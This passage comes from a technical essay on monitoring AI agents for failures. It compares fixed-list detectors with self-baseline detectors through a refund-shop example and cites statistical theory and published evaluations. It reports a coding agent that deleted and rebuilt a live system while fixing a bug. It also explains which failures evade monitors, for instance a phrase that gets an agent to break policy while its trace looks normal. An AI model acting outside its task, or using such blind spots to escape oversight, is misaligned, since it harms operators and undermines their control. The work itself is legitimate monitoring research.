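More calibration runs don't help if future good runs are different. In the test with planted instructions, Gao had 100 good cases for calibration, enough for a target false-positive rate of 10%. On new cases, the main monitors had rates of 18.7% to 20%. If the old and new cases had come from the same distribution, the chance of a rate of 18.7% or more would have been under 0.2%. These monitors had learned from labelled failures, so they were fixed-list detectors. Conformal thresholds and similar methods work with any detector that produces a score, but they fail for all of them when the good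 runs change.

### Measuring the rate of a fixed list

An engineer can write a rule or a prompt for a fixed-list detector without looking at any good runs, whereas a self-baseline detector can't be built without trusted runs. A team with a fixed-list detector may therefore have no good runs to test it on. To learn how often it raises false alarms, the team has to collect runs it knows are good and count how many the detector flags.

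A rule has no threshold to adjust, so the shop can measure the rule's false-positive rate but can change it only by rewriting the rule. Measuring the rate takes as much data as before. To be 95% confident that a rule flags fewer than 1 in 100,000 good runs, the shop would need to check about 300,000 good runs and find none flagged.

Even then, the result applies only to traffic like that in the test. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) warns against any rule that could fire on harmless activity, including activity nobody knew of when the designer wrote the rule. Suppose the shop starts accepting orders paid partly by gift card, and the agent refunds each part separately. The rule against double refunds will flag every refund on those orders, although it had never flagged a good run before.

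Tests can easily miss this problem. In an evaluation for DARPA, the US defence research agency, signature detectors caught far fewer attacks when the attacks were new, but their false-alarm rates did not rise. Axelsson suspects the rates held steady because the harmless traffic in the test had not changed. A detector with too narrow a model of harmless traffic would do well in such a test but badly on a real network.

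Classifiers can also produce false positives on inputs that differ from their training data. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* found that one type of probe flagged too many harmless prompts when they were long. The researchers had left long prompts out of the training data because including them would have taken much more compute.

### Why a baseline flags harmless novelty

As the courier bookings showed, a self-baseline detector can flag a harmless run because the trusted runs contain nothing like it. If 3% of next week's good runs include a courier booking and the detector flags them all, a false-positive rate of 1% becomes about 4%. The conformal p-value can't prevent this because the new good runs no longer resemble the old ones.

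Rare but legitimate requests are a problem even when the mix of requests stays the same. Suppose one customer in 500 returns 20 items at once, and the trusted runs contain the same share of these customers. The overall false-positive rate can be exactly what the shop chose, but these customers' runs will always be among the highest-scoring, so the same few customers will repeatedly have their refunds held up.

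Any detector can have a low overall false-positive rate even if its false alarms are concentrated in one kind of task. One of Gao's monitors, which read the agent's text, had a false-positive rate of 2.7% overall but 14.3% on tasks involving the messaging program Slack. That was only two false alarms, so the exact percentages mean little.

### Many measures and repeated checks

Rath's Agent Stability Index combines 12 measures into one score. Suppose the shop instead gives each of 12 measures its own threshold, with a false-positive rate of 1%, and flags a run if any measure is over its threshold. If the measures are independent, a good run passes all 12 with probability 0.99¹², or 88.6%, so the shop would wrongly flag 11.4% of good runs.

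Real measures usually overlap, so several may trigger together. Applying a formula from Gao's paper to this case gives a combined false positive rate between 1% and 12%, however the measures are related.

The shop could divide its 1% by 12 and allow each measure 0.083%, which keeps the combined rate at or below 1%. But a conformal threshold that strict needs 1,199 held-back runs instead of 99. The shop could instead put all the measures on a common scale, take only the most extreme one in each run, and compute the conformal p-value from that number. This needs only 99 held-back runs for a rate of 1%, and it accounts for the overlap because the held-back runs contain the same overlap. Gao handles repeated chances for a false alarm within one task similarly, by calibrating on the highest score in each task.

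False alarms also build up over time. If the shop compares each week's average number of look-ups with the baseline, and each comparison has a 1% false-positive rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in a normal year is 1 − 0.99⁵², or 41%. A higher threshold would prevent most of these alarms, but the shop might then miss an agent that does slightly too many look-ups every week.

Sequential tests are designed for repeated checks. One of the best known is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which adds up small deviations until they amount to something:

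Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k)

Here zₜ is this week's z-score, measured against the usual variation between weekly averages. Sₜ is the running total, and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. The total can't go below zero, so a long run of low weeks can't offset a later rise. CUSUM raises an alarm when the total passes a limit, h. The table shows nine weeks with k = 0.5 and h = 5.

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
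|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z-score | 0.3 | −0.4 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Total | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 3.6 | 4.7 | 5.5 |

No single week stands out, but the total passes 5 in week nine. In general, if the weekly average rises by one standard deviation and stays there, the total grows by about 0.5 a week, so the alarm comes after roughly ten weeks. Waiting for one week with a z-score above 3 would take about 44 weeks on average. CUSUM is faster without raising more false alarms. If nothing has changed, and the weekly z-scores are independent and follow a bell curve, both methods raise a false alarm less than once in 700 weeks on average.

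The limit h controls the average time between false alarms, not the share of good runs that the monitor flags. CUSUM is suited to detecting lasting changes, and one bad refund among 1,000 runs would hardly change its running total.

### Whether baselines always raise more false alarms

The operator of a self-baseline detector chooses its threshold, so it doesn't always raise more false alarms than a fixed list. As long as good runs stay the same, a detector set to flag 0.1% of them will raise far fewer false alarms than the four AutoMonitor-Bench judges discussed earlier, which flagged about a third or more of the good responses. But it might also miss nearly every failure. The useful comparison is between detection rates at the same false-positive rate.

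Axelsson compared published results with a target of 70% detection at a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000. Two anomaly detectors had false-positive rates at least ten times too high, but two from another study, which looked for abnormal patterns in programs' system calls, came close to the target. Results for signature detectors were just as mixed. The best one in the DARPA evaluation came close, and two others were at least ten times worse.

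Axelsson concluded that anomaly detection might still need much improvement, but he did not count the two system-call detectors as anomaly detection. If they learned what was normal from each program's own past calls, they were self-baseline detectors as defined here, though this is uncertain because his account also mentions training on intrusions. The comparison is rough, because the studies used different traffic and he took the most favourable figures from each, but it suggests that how well a detector is built can matter more than which kind it is.

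Harmless new behaviour raises a self-baseline detector's false-positive rate whenever it changes the features the detector measures, but it raises a fixed list's rate only if it matches an entry. If the shop sets both thresholds in advance and then keeps giving its agent new tools, the baseline will probably raise more false alarms than the list.

### Rates in deployed monitors

Anthropic has published some of the clearest figures for monitors in real use, all of them fixed-list detectors. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes classifiers trained to detect attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, using synthetic examples based on a written set of principles. In a trial, the new system flagged 0.05% of production traffic, compared with 0.38% for an earlier version. At those rates, a million similar conversations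 would produce 500 flags instead of 3,800.

These figures cover all flags, some of which may have been right, so they are upper limits on the share of traffic wrongly flagged, not false-positive rates. Because nearly all traffic is presumably harmless, the new system's false-positive rate can't be much above 0.05%.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports false-positive rates for the monitor that replaces most permission requests. A language model checks the agent's riskier actions against more than 20 rules, such as rules against mass deletion and sending internal data outside the company. It first gives a quick yes or no, erring on the side of blocking, as instructed. If it would block the action, it reconsiders with careful reasoning. Anthropic tested the monitor on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted, and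 1,000 invented attempts to leak data.

| | Harmless calls blocked | Real dangerous actions missed | Invented leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Quick check, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning step removes about 95% of the false positives, but it also makes the monitor miss more dangerous actions. The miss rate is based on only 52 dangerous actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 10% to about 30%.

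The full monitor's precision depends on how often the agent attempts something dangerous, which Anthropic doesn't report. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, about 17% of the monitor's blocks would be correct. If one in 10,000 were dangerous, only 2% would be correct, compared with about 0.1% for the quick check alone.

Even a false positive rate of 0.4% per action adds up over a long session. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, one of the companies that use the monitor, contain a block, and presents this as evidence that the monitor is useful. But the figure includes both correct and mistaken blocks. False positives alone would produce a block in about 10% of sessions if each session had about 26 checked actions and the errors were independent.

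Most of these blocks never reach a person. The agent receives the reason for the block and usually finds another way to do the task. The monitor hands over to the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic therefore treats a false positive as causing a single retry, in which case a precision of 2% may be acceptable. If the refund shop sent every flag to an employee instead, the same precision would mean 49 unnecessary checks for each failure found.

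## Which unseen failures each kind can detect

Extra false alarms may be a fair price for catching failures that nobody listed. The usual argument for self-baseline detectors goes like this:

1. An unseen failure is not on the list, so a fixed-list detector misses it.
2. It departs from the system's normal behaviour, so a self-baseline detector flags it.
3. Only a self-baseline detector can therefore catch unseen failures.

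Comparing the refund agent with its own past behaviour can reveal that it is reading strangers' order histories, as long as the baseline records whose orders it opens. But this comparison may miss unseen failures that look normal, and a fixed list may catch those that resemble listed failures.

### Unseen failures that a list still catches

A detector can still flag an unseen failure if the failure leaves a sign in the record that the detector already checks for. Suppose the shop's only rule is that no order gets two refunds. If a customer has already had a refund and a thief tricks the agent into refunding the same order to another card, the rule flags the second refund, even though nobody listed theft as a failure. If the agent reads strangers' order histories, the rule doesn't flag it, because no refund is involved.

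Sundaram, in *An Introduction to Intrusion Detection*, writes that a signature should catch variations of the same attack but is of little use against unknown methods. A more broadly written entry covers more variations. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) describes a very broad one, which requires every figure the agent states to trace back to a tool result. At the shop, this rule would catch an invented refund amount, delivery date or order total, whatever made the agent invent it.

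A self-baseline detector has no list of failures, so in one sense every failure is unseen to it. Whether it can detect a failure depends on whether the trusted runs already contain that failure or something that looks like it.

### Failures that look normal

The assumption that failures are abnormal is at least as old as Denning's model. COAST's *Intrusion Classification*, a 1999 page from a research group at Purdue University, quotes her on this point. It also divides intrusions into "misuse" intrusions, which follow known patterns, and "anomaly" intrusions, which deviate from normal use. Neither class covers an unknown attack that looks normal.

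Sundaram objects that intrusions and anomalies only partly overlap. An anomaly that isn't an intrusion causes a false alarm, and an intrusion that isn't an anomaly goes unnoticed, which he considers far more serious.

AI agents can produce many failures that look normal. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied 660 runs in which an agent served simulated customers of an airline and a shop. A run succeeded only if it left the right entries in the database, and 596 runs failed. In only 66 of those, the agent took an action that put the goal out of reach. In the rest, it stopped with the task unfinished, often after politely handing the customer over to a human, which is also how some successful runs end.

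Naagarajan and Streif had to build their baseline from successful runs only, because about 90% of the runs failed. If they had included every run, giving up would have counted as normal.

Some failures leave no trace in the record of a run. *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories* (2025) mentions external tools that fail silently, which the agent may not notice. If the refund tool reports success but the bank never pays, the shop's record looks the same as that of a good run. No monitor that reads only this record can tell the two apart, whether it uses a list or a baseline. To detect the failure, the shop would also have to check the bank's records.

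### Four kinds of failure

A failure can be on or off the list, and it can resemble the trusted runs or differ from them. The table gives an example of each combination at the refund shop and shows which detector flags it.

| | Unlike the trusted runs | Like the trusted runs |
|---|---|---|
| **On the list** | The agent refunds the same order twice. *Both detectors flag it.* | The agent has skipped the deadline check since its first day. *Only the fixed-list detector flags it.* |
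| **Off the list** | The agent starts reading strangers' order histories. *Only the self-baseline detector flags it.* | Since its first day, the agent has rounded partial refunds down to the nearest pound. *Neither detector flags it.* |

The usual argument for baselines considers only the bottom left cell. It overlooks the right-hand column, where a baseline is no help.

A failure's place in the table depends on the detectors as well as the failure. If a customer complains about the rounding and the shop adds it to the list, the rounding moves up a row. If the baseline records only the sequence of tool calls, the snooping moves to the right, because the system has looked up several orders in succession before.

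A new failure can also belong in the right-hand column. Suppose somebody finds a phrase that gets the agent to accept returns a week late. The agent then makes the same tool calls as in any other refund and sends the same sort of e-mail. In general, a detector that compares a system only with its own past misses misconduct that stays within the system's usual behaviour.

### The best possible test

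Statistics provides a common description of both kinds of detector. Let x be everything a monitor records about a run. Let p(x) be the probability of that record among good runs and q(x) its probability among failures. In 1933, Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved that, among all tests with a given false-positive rate, the one with the highest detection rate flags the runs with the highest likelihood ratio:

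q(x) / p(x)

The best runs to flag are therefore those that are much more common among failures than among good runs. They need not be the rarest. Suppose the shop divides its runs into four types and somehow knows how common each one is. (Opening another customer's order is sometimes legitimate, for example when somebody returns a gift.)

| Type of run | Share of good runs, p | Share of failures, q | q/p |
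|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refund | 92% | 37% | 0.4 |
| Opens another customer's order | 4% | 60% | 15 |
| Books a courier | 3% | 2% | 0.7 |
| Customer returns 20 items | 1% | 1% | 1 |

If the shop can accept a false-positive rate of 4%, the best test flags every run that opens another customer's order, and it catches 60% of the failures. A detector that flags the rarest types of run first flags the 20-item returns and the courier bookings, which also make up 4% of good runs but only 3% of the failures. Flagging 4% of all runs at random would catch 4% of the failures.

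Nobody knows the real q, so each kind of detector replaces it with a guess.

A fixed-list detector's estimate of what failures look like comes from known failures. If a classifier is trained on equal numbers of good and failing runs, its ideal output is q/(p + q), where p and q are the run's probabilities among good and failing runs. This output increases with the likelihood ratio q/p, but q reflects only the failures in the training data. If none of them involved opening another customer's order, the ideal classifier would give a run that did so a score of zero, lower than an ordinary refund. Real classifiers extrapolate from their examples and may do better or worse than that. *TrajAD* creates its own failures by changing a step in a good run and completing the run from there, so its q describes runs broken in that way. How well it works on real failures depends on how closely they resemble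 the manufactured ones.

A self-baseline detector estimates p from the trusted runs and flags runs where p is low. This ranks runs as the likelihood ratio would if q were the same for every possible run, because a constant divided by p is highest where p is lowest. Le Lan and Dinh (2020) credit this interpretation to Bishop in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*. The Mahalanobis distance d works this way too. If the good runs follow a bell curve, their density is proportional to e^(−d²/2), so a large d means a low density.

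*A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection* (Steinwart, Hush and Scovel, 2005) starts from the idea that anomalies are "not concentrated". It shows that finding regions of low density is a classification problem: separating normal data from a reference distribution, which is usually flat. With a flat reference, a self-baseline detector is therefore equivalent to a classifier trained on imaginary failures scattered evenly over everything that could happen.

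A flat q assigns 25% of failures to each of the shop's four types. The 20-item returns then have the highest ratio, at 25, and the ordinary refunds have the lowest, at about 0.3. The flat q is a poor guess for this shop because the real failures are concentrated in one type.

The shop can't avoid guessing by allowing for every possible q. Le Lan and Dinh cite a result that no test can beat chance if the distribution of outliers is left completely open. Flagging 5% of runs at random catches 5% of failures, whatever they look like. A more sophisticated detector with the same false-positive rate catches more of some failures, but nobody can guarantee that it will always catch more than 5%. If the failures look just like good runs, it catches 5% of them, and if they look like the good runs it passes, it catches none.

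### Why rarity depends on the features

If x is a number on a continuous scale, p(x) is a density, meaning probability per unit of the scale. Changing the scale changes the density, even though the runs stay the same.

Suppose the refunds in good runs average £50, with many small refunds and few large ones, so that their density is p(x) = (1/50)e^(−x/50). The shop could record each refund in pounds. It could also record the share of good refunds that are no larger, a number called u. The function that turns x into u is the cumulative distribution:

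u = 1 − e^(−x/50)

The shop can always convert u back into pounds, so no information is lost. The density on the new scale is the old density divided by the rate at which u changes with x. That rate is (1/50)e^(−x/50), which equals p(x), so the new density is p(x)/p(x) = 1 everywhere.

| Refund | Density per pound | u | Density on the scale of u |
|---|---|---|---|
| £20 | 0.013 | 0.33 | 1 |
| £100 | 0.0027 | 0.86 | 1 |
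| £500 | 0.0000009 | 0.99995 | 1 |

Measured in pounds, the density at a £500 refund is about 15,000 times lower than at a £20 refund. On the scale of u, every refund has the same density, so a detector that flags low density cannot distinguish between them. Le Lan and Dinh show that the same method works for any number of features, by transforming them one at a time.

Flagging 0.99995 because it is close to the top of the scale assumes that failures involve large sums, which is a guess about q. If a thief were collecting hundreds of £3 refunds, the shop would need to look at the bottom of the scale.

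Le Lan and Dinh go further and prove that a reversible change in how the possible runs are described can make their densities follow practically any ranking. Fixing the overall shape of the distribution doesn't help, because with two or more features such a change can still swap the densities of a normal point and an abnormal one. In their example, an image has 15,625 pixels, almost all close to black, and a person would pick out the few white ones. But the white pixels are so similar to one another that their density is as high as that of the black ones, so a density-based detector flags a certain dark grey instead, even if it uses the exact p.

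The likelihood ratio doesn't have this problem. A change of scale multiplies p and q by the same factor at each point, so the factor cancels.

Tool calls are discrete, so the cumulative distribution trick doesn't directly apply to them. But a similar problem arises when the shop decides which runs count as the same type. In the example above, 92% of good runs were ordinary refunds. If the shop sells 100 equally popular products and records which one the customer returned, that type splits into 100 types with 0.92% of good runs each. Each type of ordinary refund is now rarer than a 20-item return, which makes up 1% of good runs. If the product has nothing to do with failure, the likelihood ratio is still 0.4, because q for each type has also been divided by 100.

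These results show that rarity alone does not guarantee detection, but not that baselines fail in practice. Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that people rarely design features to mislead a detector.

### When good examples are enough

A closely related problem in machine learning is out-of-distribution detection, which means learning from familiar data alone to recognise data of a new sort. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues asked when this is possible. They extended their answer in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024).

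In their framework, a situation is a pair of distributions, one for familiar data and one for new data. Detection is learnable over a set of situations if a single algorithm, given enough familiar examples, can get as close as desired to the best achievable error rate in every situation in the set. The algorithm's input doesn't specify which situation applies and contains only familiar examples, which in the shop's case are the trusted runs, with no failures.

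Detection isn't learnable if the set includes every possible situation. Good and failing runs may overlap, and we can't tell from the trusted runs how many runs in the overlap are failures.

Ruling out overlap still isn't enough in general. Fang and colleagues prove that an ordinary fully connected neural network can learn to separate normal behaviour from failures in every case where the two don't overlap only if the number of possible inputs is finite. The early detectors of tool calls and system calls fit this condition fairly well. Five tools can form only 25 pairs, so the shop will eventually record every pair that occurs in good runs and can then flag all the others. Continuous features, such as activations, can take infinitely many values, so the shop could never record them all. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detection algorithm to work everywhere.

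They had also conjectured in 2022 that detection would be learnable if the possible rules were simple enough and one of them was perfect. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, disproved this using a set of very simple rules, each of which accepts every number between 0 and 1 except one. Suppose failures always produce that one forbidden number. However many good runs the shop collects, countless numbers won't have come up yet, and any of them could be the forbidden one. A detector that flags them all will flag nearly every new good run, while one that flags none will miss every failure.

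Garov and Chaudhuri also found conditions under which detection is possible. The simplest is that every failure lies more than some known distance, τ, from every possible good run. The detector can then store the trusted runs, pass any new run within τ of one of them, and flag the rest. It never misses a failure, because no failure is that close to a good run. At first it also flags many good runs, but it flags fewer as the trusted runs cover more of the system's normal behaviour.

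| What the shop knows about failures | Can it learn to detect them from good runs alone? |
|---|---|
| Nothing | No |
| They never coincide with good runs | Not in general |
| They are always more than a known distance from good runs | Yes, but nobody can say in advance how many runs it will take |
| The same, and good runs stay within a region of known size | Yes, and the shop can calculate a sufficient number of runs in advance |

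Knowing the distance means already knowing something about q, namely that no failure occurs close to a good run. Le Lan and Dinh doubt assumptions like this, since even slight random noise in the data can make two separate distributions overlap. The agents that politely gave up on their customers are another reason for doubt, because on many features their runs are probably no further from a successful run than two successful runs are from each other.

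### Choosing features so that failures stand out

Defenders of baselines can reasonably reply that q doesn't have to be flat. The detector works well enough if most failures land where good runs are rare, and the right features can make that happen. Garov and Chaudhuri note that a suitably trained neural network often separates new data clearly from familiar data in its internal representations. They suggest that practical methods may succeed because real data are easier to handle than the theory's worst case.

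The shop can do something similar by hand. If it measures the length of the agent's e-mails, it can't tell snooping runs from good ones. If it counts how many different customers' orders the agent opens in a run, nearly all good runs have a count of one or two, while snooping runs have five or ten. The same feature would also catch an agent that confused two customers with similar names and kept opening the wrong person's orders, a failure nobody at the shop had thought of. A good feature can therefore detect many failures that nobody has listed.

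Naagarajan and Streif's results show how much the choice matters. They scored the same runs on several features. For one, they recorded the model's activations just before each step, measured how many standard deviations they lay from the average of the successful runs, and used the largest distance in each run as its score. For the text, they converted the agent's messages into vectors and measured their distance from the successful runs' average. The table gives the AUROCs.

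| Feature | Airline | Shop | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Text | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Length of the run's text | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.64 |

Run length is a useful sign of failure at the airline, where failing agents worked longer before giving up. At the shop, failing runs were slightly shorter, so a detector that flagged long runs would have done a little worse than chance. Length also accounts for some of the activations' success. When Naagarajan and Streif adjusted for it, the AUROC for both together fell from 0.79 to 0.68.

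The usefulness of the text depended on which language model played the customers. When Naagarajan and Streif replaced GPT-4o in that role with an open model, the AUROC for text dropped from 0.81 to 0.55, while the AUROC for activations rose slightly, from 0.78 to 0.81. If a shop's customers began to write differently, its text baseline might stop working even though its agent had not changed.

Whether a detector catches a single strange step also depends on how it combines the steps of a run. *Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) argues that averaging the vectors of all the steps dilutes the strange one. For example, if one step in 20 lies 10 units from normal and the rest are exactly normal, the average moves by only half a unit. Scoring each run by its strangest step avoids this, although Naagarajan and Streif found that it was not the best choice on most of their datasets.

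Advani's detector instead learns its own features, using a neural network trained to recognise whether a plan suits its task and whether the steps follow a sensible order. It had F1 scores of 0.88 to 0.94 on test sets with equal numbers of good and bad plans, where flagging every plan would score 0.67. Standard methods that used ready-made vectors scored at most 0.69. But part of the detector's training is contrastive, which normally means showing the network mismatched pairs of task and plan as bad examples. If that was done here, the features reflect an assumption about what failures look like, even though nobody labelled any real ones.

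Hand-picked features contain such guesses too. The shop would count how many customers' orders the agent opened only if somebody suspected that opening too many might be a problem. According to Sundaram, choosing what to measure is an open issue for anomaly detection in general, because nobody knows exactly which measurements predict intrusions. The reply therefore defends baselines against Le Lan and Dinh's objection by accepting its main point, that a detector needs some prior knowledge of the failures. That knowledge can be much vaguer than a list, which is an advantage. But the engineers who choose the features may well be the people who wrote the list. If it never occurred to them that an agent might snoop, they may not have recorded whose orders it opened, and then both detectors would miss the snooping.

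A detector that uses activations doesn't depend on the engineers' imagination in this way, since it can use all of them, but it is still far from a complete solution. When Naagarajan and Streif removed every run in which a tool reported an error, leaving 73 failures and 62 successes, the AUROC for activations was 0.62, with a margin of error from 0.52 to 0.72.

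## Measured comparisons of the two kinds, alone and combined

A fair test of how well a detector catches new failures must use failures its builders had never seen. Network security has the longest record of such tests.

### The DARPA evaluations

In 1998, DARPA sponsored a test of intrusion detectors on a private network that MIT's Lincoln Laboratory had built to imitate a small Air Force base. Software simulated hundreds of secretaries, programmers and managers sending mail, browsing the web and logging in to remote machines. *Evaluating Intrusion Detection Systems*, by Lippmann, Fried and colleagues, describes the test. Six research groups received seven weeks of traffic with the attacks labelled, for tuning their detectors, and then had to find the attacks in two more weeks of unlabelled traffic. Some of these attacks were of types absent from the training data. Most of the groups relied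 on hand-written signatures or on patterns learned from the labelled attacks, but one used neural networks to look for abnormal sequences of system calls.

At ten false alarms a day, the best detectors caught 63% to 93% of the old attacks, depending on the category. The network carried about 66,000 normal sessions a day, so ten false alarms is a false-positive rate of 0.015%. But the best detectors missed roughly half of the new attacks in two of the four categories, attacks that overload a service and attacks that break in from outside. The table gives the results for old and new attacks together.

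| Category | Attacks in the test | Best detection rate | New attacks compared with old ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning machines for weak points | 17 | 97% | Much the same |
| A user seizing administrator rights | 38 | 60–70% | Different weaknesses, similar traces |
| Crashing or overloading a service | 43 | 65% | Almost every detector missed three new types |
| An outsider gaining access | 22 | Under 35% | Different services and methods |

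The lists worked well on new attacks that left a familiar trace. Attackers who seize administrator rights tend to open a command session with those rights, whichever weakness they used to get them, and the detectors already checked for that session. The break-ins had no such trace in common. One hid its commands in what looked like ordinary web browsing. Sometimes a much smaller change was enough to avoid detection. Most detectors missed a variant of an old attack in which the attacker downloaded smaller files than in the training data.

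Lincoln Laboratory designed the 1999 evaluation mainly to test detectors on new attacks. Eight groups entered 18 systems, and the test included more than 200 attacks of 58 types. The training data included two weeks of attack-free traffic, which a self-baseline detector needs. *Analysis and Results of the 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation* (Lippmann, Haines and colleagues, 2000) reports that the best systems caught 72% of the old attacks but only 19% of the new ones, again at no more than ten false alarms a day. No system detected any attack from ten of the 58 types.

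The 19% detection rate for unseen attacks comes from the best system in each category, of whatever kind. Some entrants were anomaly detectors, so the figure cannot be taken as the rate for signatures alone. Lippmann and colleagues found the anomaly detectors promising because they could detect some attacks without any signature, but did not report their results on new attacks separately. The evaluation therefore shows that new attacks were much harder to detect, but not which kind of detector was better at detecting them.

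The groups also worked out why their systems had missed attacks. Some signatures did not cover new variants, and rules that flagged rapid scans missed slow ones. But many systems missed attacks because they did not monitor the traffic in which the attacks were visible. For example, several attacks used the service that translates website names into addresses, which many systems either ignored or examined too superficially. A baseline built from the same records would have missed these attacks too.

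### Doubts about the simulated traffic

A self-baseline detector later did far better on the 1999 data. Mahoney's *A Machine Learning Approach to Detecting Attacks by Identifying Anomalies* describes a system that learns rules for normal network traffic from attack-free data. Because traffic comes in bursts, the system considers both how often an event occurs and how long ago it last occurred. The best version detected 75% of novel attacks by unauthorised users at ten false alarms a day.

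That figure can't be compared directly with the 19% in the original evaluation, because the two cover different sets of attacks and the 1999 entrants didn't have the answers, which Lincoln Laboratory has since published. Mahoney also qualifies the result, which is reasonable because the traffic was simulated.

Lippmann and colleagues warn that false-alarm rates on their network may not match those on a real one. Their traffic was light and its mix stayed roughly constant, whereas real traffic varies widely between places and over time. Such steady traffic particularly favours self-baseline detectors, because harmless new behaviour usually causes their false alarms.

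Lincoln Laboratory adjusted how often certain words appeared in mail, login sessions and files, so that a keyword-based detector used by the Air Force would raise about as many false alarms as it did in real use. Lippmann and colleagues list other ways their traffic resembled the real base's, but they don't mention how often users did something harmless for the first time. The data are therefore a better guide to the false alarms of keyword lists than to those of baselines.

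The finding that lists miss many new attacks is more reliable. Whether a signature matches an attack depends on the signature and on the traces the attack leaves, so unrealistic background traffic makes little difference.

### Attacks newer than the rules

Holm (2014), in *Signature Based Intrusion Detection for Zero-Day Attacks*, tested the common claim that signatures can't detect attacks that are new to them. Holm ran 356 severe attacks against Snort, a widely used signature-based system, with an old set of official rules. In theory, the rules should have covered 173 of the attacks. The other 183 were newer than the rules.

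Snort detected 54% of the known attacks and 17% of the new ones, so the claim that rules cannot catch new attacks is wrong as usually stated. Snort caught new attacks when they did something its rules already treated as suspicious, such as requesting a sensitive file. But some of those rules were prone to false alarms or easy for an attacker to evade, and after examining them Holm conservatively estimated the detection rate for new attacks at 8.2%.

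Snort detected only 54% of the attacks that its rules should have covered, so adding a failure to a list doesn't ensure that the detector will recognise it. An attack can exploit the weakness named in a rule without matching the rule's pattern.

Holm did not test an anomaly detector on the same attacks. Snort's 17% and Mahoney's 75% are a poor comparison because the attacks and the traffic were different. But Holm's test and the DARPA results together give a plausible range for lists in network security. The lists' detection rate for new attacks was between a quarter and a third of their rate for known ones.

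### What practitioners use and trust

Lists have remained the norm in network security despite these results. Vermeer, Kadenko and colleagues (2023) report that alerts still typically come from systems that compare traffic with rules or signatures, although experts were predicting the end of rule-based detection as early as 2010.

This probably has as much to do with convenience as with detection rates. A security company can write a rule once and send it to thousands of customers, while each customer has to learn its own baseline. Forrest's and Hofmeyr's group found that even two universities running the same printing program shared only a minority of their normal sequences. Someone reading an alert from a rule can also see what the problem is. An anomaly score shows only that something is unusual, so somebody has to find out whether it matters, and when attacks are rare they spend most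 of that time on false alarms.

Experts asked about AI systems put more weight on unusual behaviour. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 people about how outsiders might detect an AI system operating outside human control. The interviewees, who worked in fields such as AI security, cybersecurity operations and the investigation of public records, considered a system's output the most reliable behavioural sign. They consistently recommended looking for agents that do far more than their task requires and agents that apply great sophistication to a trivial goal. They considered activity at a pace no human could sustain a weaker sign, because it is easy to mimic.

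Either kind of detector could look for an agent doing more than its task needs. If the refund agent makes 40 look-ups for one refund, a judge whose list includes "does much more than the customer asked" may well flag it. A baseline made from similar requests would also flag it and show how unusual 40 is.

Bollinger and colleagues describe an incident from December 2025, in which a coding agent at Amazon Web Services was given a routine bug to fix. The agent decided that the most efficient solution was to delete and rebuild the live system, which caused a 13-hour outage. A rule against deleting live systems would have caught this. A baseline of ordinary bug fixes would most likely have caught it too, because hardly any of them involve deleting everything. To prevent the outage, either monitor would have had to stop the agent before it acted.

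The interviews are evidence of what experienced people expect to work. Bollinger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has validated their methods against real cases of lost control, because none have been confirmed.

### Nine detectors on agent runs

Naagarajan and Streif made the most direct comparison for AI agents, testing both kinds of detector on their airline and shop runs. The agent was Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, which succeeded in 64 of its 660 runs. They used these 64 as the trusted runs and left each one out of the baseline when scoring it.

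| Detector | Compares the run with | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Distance of activations from successful runs | The agent's own past | 0.787 |
| Number of steps | Nothing (more steps means more suspicious) | 0.716 |
| Tool errors* | A list | 0.684 |
| Repeated tool calls and messages | A list | 0.670 |
| Length of the run's text | Nothing (longer means more suspicious) | 0.640 |
| Tool sequences not found in successful runs | The agent's own past | 0.619 |
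| Phrases typical of giving up* | A list | 0.594 |
| Distance of text from successful runs | The agent's own past | 0.551 |
| A language model asked whether the run failed | A list with one broad entry | 0.433 |

*\* Measured on a smaller set of 165 runs, 21 of them successful.*

A self-baseline detector came first, but two others finished near the bottom. One of those two, based on tool sequences, is close to the method Forrest and colleagues used on sendmail. It records which tool follows which in successful runs, then measures how many of a new run's steps are missing from that record and how often the agent calls the same tool twice in a row. It did poorly because most of the failing agents used ordinary tools in an ordinary order and then stopped too soon.

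The repetition detector had a similar problem. Its simplest form, which checked only tool calls, found repetition in 27% of the failing runs and 14% of the successful ones. An agent that gives up early doesn't repeat itself, so nearly three-quarters of the failures contained no repetition to detect.

Counting steps, a very simple measure, worked surprisingly well at the airline, where its AUROC was 0.769, almost the same as the 0.783 for activations. At the shop, its AUROC fell to 0.585, while activations scored 0.794. The main advantage of activations over counting steps was therefore that they worked in both places.

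Many companies couldn't use the best detector because it needs the model's activations. If the refund shop rents its model from a company that doesn't reveal them, it can use only the other detectors in the table, and the best of those counts steps. A baseline built from the agent's text or tool sequences would have been more work than counting steps and less accurate on these runs.

### Why the judge did so badly

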